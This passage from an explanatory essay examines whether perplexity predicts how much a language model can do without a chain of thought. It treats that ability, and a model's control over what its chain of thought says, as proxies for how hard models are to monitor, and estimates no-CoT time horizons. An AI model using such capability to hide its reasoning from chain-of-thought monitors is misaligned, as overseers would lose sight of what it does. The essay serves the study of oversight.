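where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th token of a text it had not seen. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among eight equally likely tokens.

A link between perplexity and performance without written steps is plausible, because predicting text largely tests what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. When a textbook goes straight from a question to its result, the model has to predict that result in one pass. A model that does this better has lower perplexity and can solve more problems without written steps. But perplexity averages over all kinds of text, so a model can also lower it by learning more facts or a better sense of style.

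Pachocki and colleagues use no-CoT capability as one of two proxies for how hard a model is to monitor. The other is the model's ability to control what it writes in its chain of thought, an ability that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase. They call both proxies imperfect but conclude that, together, the two suggest models become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. The main weakness of the first proxy is that a model able to do a task without written steps may still write out its reasoning.

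If the link holds, most of the growth at OpenAI should be recent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the company's published perplexity scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Progress in that period came mainly from later training and the move to reasoning models, that is, from better use of a chain of thought. Perplexity then improved sharply up to GPT-6.2, and an unreleased internal model scores better still. OpenAI measured these scores on a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that, but warns against comparing scores between companies, because models that split text into different tokens get different scores for the same text.

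In an analysis published on 5 December 2026, draganover makes the stronger claim that improvements in perplexity consistently increase what models can do without a chain of thought. According to Barlark, draganover tested this relationship on 25 open-weight models and estimates that OpenAI's internal model can do tasks that take a person 25 minutes, with error bars from 15 to 50 minutes. If the trend continues, the figure would reach an hour in 2027.

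On Greenblatt's trend, 3.5 minutes would have grown to only about nine minutes in a year, below the lower end of that range. Growth may have sped up, as the perplexity scores would suggest. The two estimates also use different models and may use different tasks and timings, so their ratio isn't a reliable growth rate.

The role of architecture is less clear. GPT-6 Astra looks normal on OpenAI's line, but OpenAI included Astra when fitting it. Barlark reports that draganover refitted the line without Astra, which put Astra about 6.6 standard deviations above it on one benchmark and GPT-6.2 Astra about 8 above it on another. So perplexity alone probably doesn't explain how well these models perform without written steps. Looping, which OpenAI has not clearly confirmed, is one possible explanation for the rest. However, both models have much lower perplexity than earlier ones, so the comparison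 extends the line far beyond the data used to fit it and could be misleading.

The post's policy conclusion is that stopping the growth of no-CoT capability would probably require stopping improvements in perplexity, but that this would not be enough. In a small example of why, Deng and colleagues taught GPT-2 Small to multiply nine-digit numbers without a chain by changing how they trained it, starting from the same base model. draganover asks all leading companies to publish how perplexity and no-CoT time horizons are related in their models, as OpenAI has done.

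### Minutes of human work and steps in series

A task that takes a person 25 minutes may involve very little depth, because people do one thing at a time even when they don't have to. Each of the four tasks below would take a person 25 minutes at the assumed pace.

| Task | Assumed pace | Steps that depend on one another, as a person does it | Rounds with the best known method |
|---|---|---|---|
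| Finding one relevant clause among 300 | 5 seconds per clause | almost none | a few |
| Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 500 | 3 seconds per number | 499 | 2, with the formula $n(n+1)/2$ and $n = 500$ as input |
| Following 750 swaps of five cups | 2 seconds per swap | 750 | 10 |
| Scrambling a number with 100 rounds like those of SHA-1 | 15 seconds per round | 100 | about 100 |

A transformer can compare all 300 clauses with the question at once, since attention works on every position in parallel. For the sum, a known formula replaces hundreds of additions. Competition mathematics often allows similar shortcuts. A contestant may spend most of the time looking for the right idea and following false trails, while a model that recognises the type of problem can go directly to a short calculation. If each layer could do one round, only the last task would exceed the depth of an 80-layer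 model, and that task is also the least similar to benchmark questions.

Human time gives a rough upper limit on the number of consecutive steps, but no lower limit. If a person needs at least a second for each deliberate step, 25 minutes can't contain more than 1,500 of them in a row. A rise in the horizon from a few minutes to 25 could mean that models carry out longer series of dependent steps in one pass, but broader knowledge, more parallel work or more reliable use of the same layers would produce the same rise.

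Measuring serial steps directly requires problems with a known number of them, like the chained equations Brauer and colleagues used to test filler. The earlier example has four dependent operations, and a person could finish it in well under a minute. To be informative about depth, such tests also need longer versions and a matched set of problems that have a shortcut, as Z60 is for A5. On that pair, the Qwen3 models were already scoring at chance with four elements, so the test could not distinguish the two groups.
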